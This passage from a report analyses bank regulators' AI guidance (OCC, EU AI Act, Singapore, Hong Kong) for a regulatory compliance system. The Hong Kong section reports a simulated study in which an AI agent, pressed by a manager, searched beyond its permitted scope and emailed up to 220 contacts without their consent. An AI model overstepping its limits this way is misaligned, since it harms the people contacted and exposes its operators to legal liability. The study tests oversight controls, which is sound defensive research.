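| MiniCheck | Scores whether the sources support each sentence | Probably, if it only scores text |

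The agencies exclude generative models from the guidance whatever their task, so it does not cover the step in which Llama 3 decides whether a gap is full, partial or absent. The exclusion applies even though a bank could argue that Llama 3 acts as an ordinary classifier when it only chooses among three labels.

A bank can test the whole chain to the same standard as the parts the guidance covers, because the agencies expect a bank's own risk management to determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. Validating only the covered parts would be a mistake, since a test of LEGAL-BERT alone would not show how its extraction errors affect the final answer.

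The guidance might not apply at all to the rule engine that Simpson and colleagues sell, because a generative model drafts the rules and the engine applies them mechanically.

In April the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, cites a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination. Examiners ask how a bank organizes human review, who can intervene when a system fails, whether the bank can shut it down and what the backup plan is. They also base questions on existing guidance on models and vendors, so the formal exclusion may matter less in practice.

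### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners, as Bulletin 2026-54. The name comes from a recent executive order and refers to the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, so it doesn't imply abilities beyond human ones. The OCC considers the framework most applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest. Together, the two documents address every part of a system like ComplianceNLP that involves AI.

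Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the OCC's framework, which distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves each output before anyone uses it. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The right level of involvement may depend on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, whether its actions are reversible and how many cases it handles.

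The parallel run had a human in the loop for every output. Guo and colleagues plan less review of low-severity findings, which would move analysts towards being on the loop for those. Neither arrangement is enough for unflagged updates, because there is no finding to approve and nothing to prompt an intervention. A bank could truthfully tell an examiner that a person approves every gap report, even though nobody reads the 87% of updates that produced no report.

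The OCC suggests that banks classify a system's risk by the consequences of failure, how much decision-making they hand over and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple program that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. A compliance system is comparable to the drafting model while people still read the updates themselves. Once they stop, the system's output determines which updates nobody examines, so its risk classification should probably rise even if the software stays the same.

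On performance, the framework suggests monitoring both averages and rare events that could cause serious harm. In the parallel run, for example, three of the 47 known misses were critical. If there had been nine critical misses and everything else had stayed the same, estimated recall would have fallen only from 96.0% to 95.5%. A manager watching that average would hardly notice that critical misses had tripled. Critical misses are few enough that a bank can investigate each one instead of waiting for a trend.

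Under the framework, a bank may document what a system is for, what it may access and when people must review its work, both before deployment and after any material change. The OCC suggests adapting validation to models that suppliers update continuously, which would give a bank a reason to rerun its own test cases when such a model changes.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its framework for examiners. Morrison Foerster confirms that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, but adds that it shows them what examiners may consider. A compliance department that can explain how it would detect a critical miss will probably have an easier examination than one that can only describe its approval process.

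### The EU AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk AI systems (Langer, 2026). Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (which the Act calls "automation bias"), and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

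In the chatbot trial by Ding and colleagues, a fixed warning rarely changed people's estimated trust, so awareness alone may not achieve much. Competence is also hard to maintain. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep the skill to oversee AI through practice, and that AI now does the work that used to give them that practice. An analyst who only reads gap reports may gradually get worse at reading regulations. Regularly reading a random sample manually would help maintain that skill and also measure how many gaps the system misses.

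Article 72 is the closest the EU AI Act comes to requiring drift monitoring. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. A bank that develops a system for its own use counts as the provider. Organizations that use high-risk systems must also monitor them, but a bank can meet that duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

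These duties probably don't apply to a tool that compares regulations with a bank's policies. In finance, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers assessing people's creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The list also includes software that helps courts or dispute-resolution bodies interpret the law, but not software that helps a compliance department do so. A bank should be more careful if it adds AI that uses review logs to evaluate individual analysts, because the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

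Banks have some time to settle such questions because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### The UK, Singapore and Hong Kong

Some officials doubt that human review deserves so much weight. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. Accountability may give a senior manager a reason to pay for an audit that finds missed gaps, though it doesn't reveal them by itself.

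Singapore has gone further than the US in setting expectations for AI. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). They take effect a year later, and institutions may phase them in. MAS expects firms to assign clear responsibility for AI, manage its risks, including those from outside suppliers, throughout its life, and apply controls in proportion to the risk.

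Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists human oversight, monitoring and change management among the controls proposed in the draft. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* adds that oversight should take account of automation bias and decision fatigue, and that firms should document interventions. An override log would provide some of that documentation, but it would not show whether analysts had caught most of the errors. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agentic AI needs further guidance.

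Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, describes a 2024 circular from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission on the use of generative language models by licensed firms of every size. For high-risk uses, firms must validate the model, test its robustness, tell users they are dealing with AI and have a person review each output before it reaches the user. Voroshilov objects that this kind of review can't reveal some serious failures.

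### Failures that output review can miss

Voroshilov's evidence comes from a simulated Hong Kong asset management firm. An AI agent had to email quarterly performance updates to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. Only 14 of the 415 fictional contacts met all three conditions. A manager then sent up to six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people, without telling it to contact anyone ineligible.

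When its instructions described the job vaguely, the agent contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. In the worst run it emailed 220 people, 131 of whom had not demonstrably consented. (Voroshilov puts the share without consent at 94%, but 131 of 220 is 60%. The 94% matches the share outside the group of 14.) Under Hong Kong law, marketing to people without their consent is punishable by up to three years in prison.

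Voroshilov reports that every email was well formed, with correct returns and a correct benchmark comparison. A compliance officer who read only the text would have found nothing wrong, because the fault lay in who received the emails. In some runs the agent put as many as 50 addresses in a visible field, which a reviewer could have noticed, and a reviewer who compared each recipient with the consent records would have found the main problem. Reviewers therefore need the information to judge whether the agent should have sent an email, as well as the text.

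Voroshilov tested four controls: written limits on who could receive the email, a search tool that refused wider queries, a log of authorized and actual searches, and a check of each recipient before sending.

| Controls | Runs in which the agent searched too widely | Runs in which it contacted ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Written limits only | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
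| Log and check before sending | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Written limits, log and check | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All four | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The second row shows why a log is useful. The agent looked up ineligible people in all 15 runs but contacted them in only four, so a firm that monitored only sent emails would have had no warning in the other 11. The check before sending prevented every breach. With only the log and the check in place, however, the agent kept trying, and in two runs it contacted nobody.

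Voroshilov concludes that each control is sufficient alone, but the results don't establish this. Written limits alone failed in four runs, the log doesn't restrain the agent, and no run tested the restricted search tool by itself. Zero breaches in 15 runs is still compatible with a true breach rate of up to 18%. The main experiments used one model, and breaches were judged only by Voroshilov, who has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The study still shows convincingly that a set of individually correct messages can break the law.

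A gap report can mislead in a similar way. Every sentence may be accurate and supported by the cited provisions, while the report omits a duty it should have included. In the liquidity example, the text search alone would have dropped a relevant Basel passage, and an analyst could have approved a well-written report that left it out.

A bank can find such omissions by comparing each regulator's list of publications with the documents collected, and the provisions in each document with the duties extracted. The log should also include passages that the search step considered and dropped. If a new rule contains 40 sentences with "shall" or "must" and the system extracted duties from 31 of them, an analyst would read the other nine, which takes far less time than reading the whole rule.

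This comparison would reveal dropped text, but not text that the system processed and misinterpreted. It would also miss many implied duties, because they often lack words such as "shall". Somebody still has to read the regulation independently to find those.
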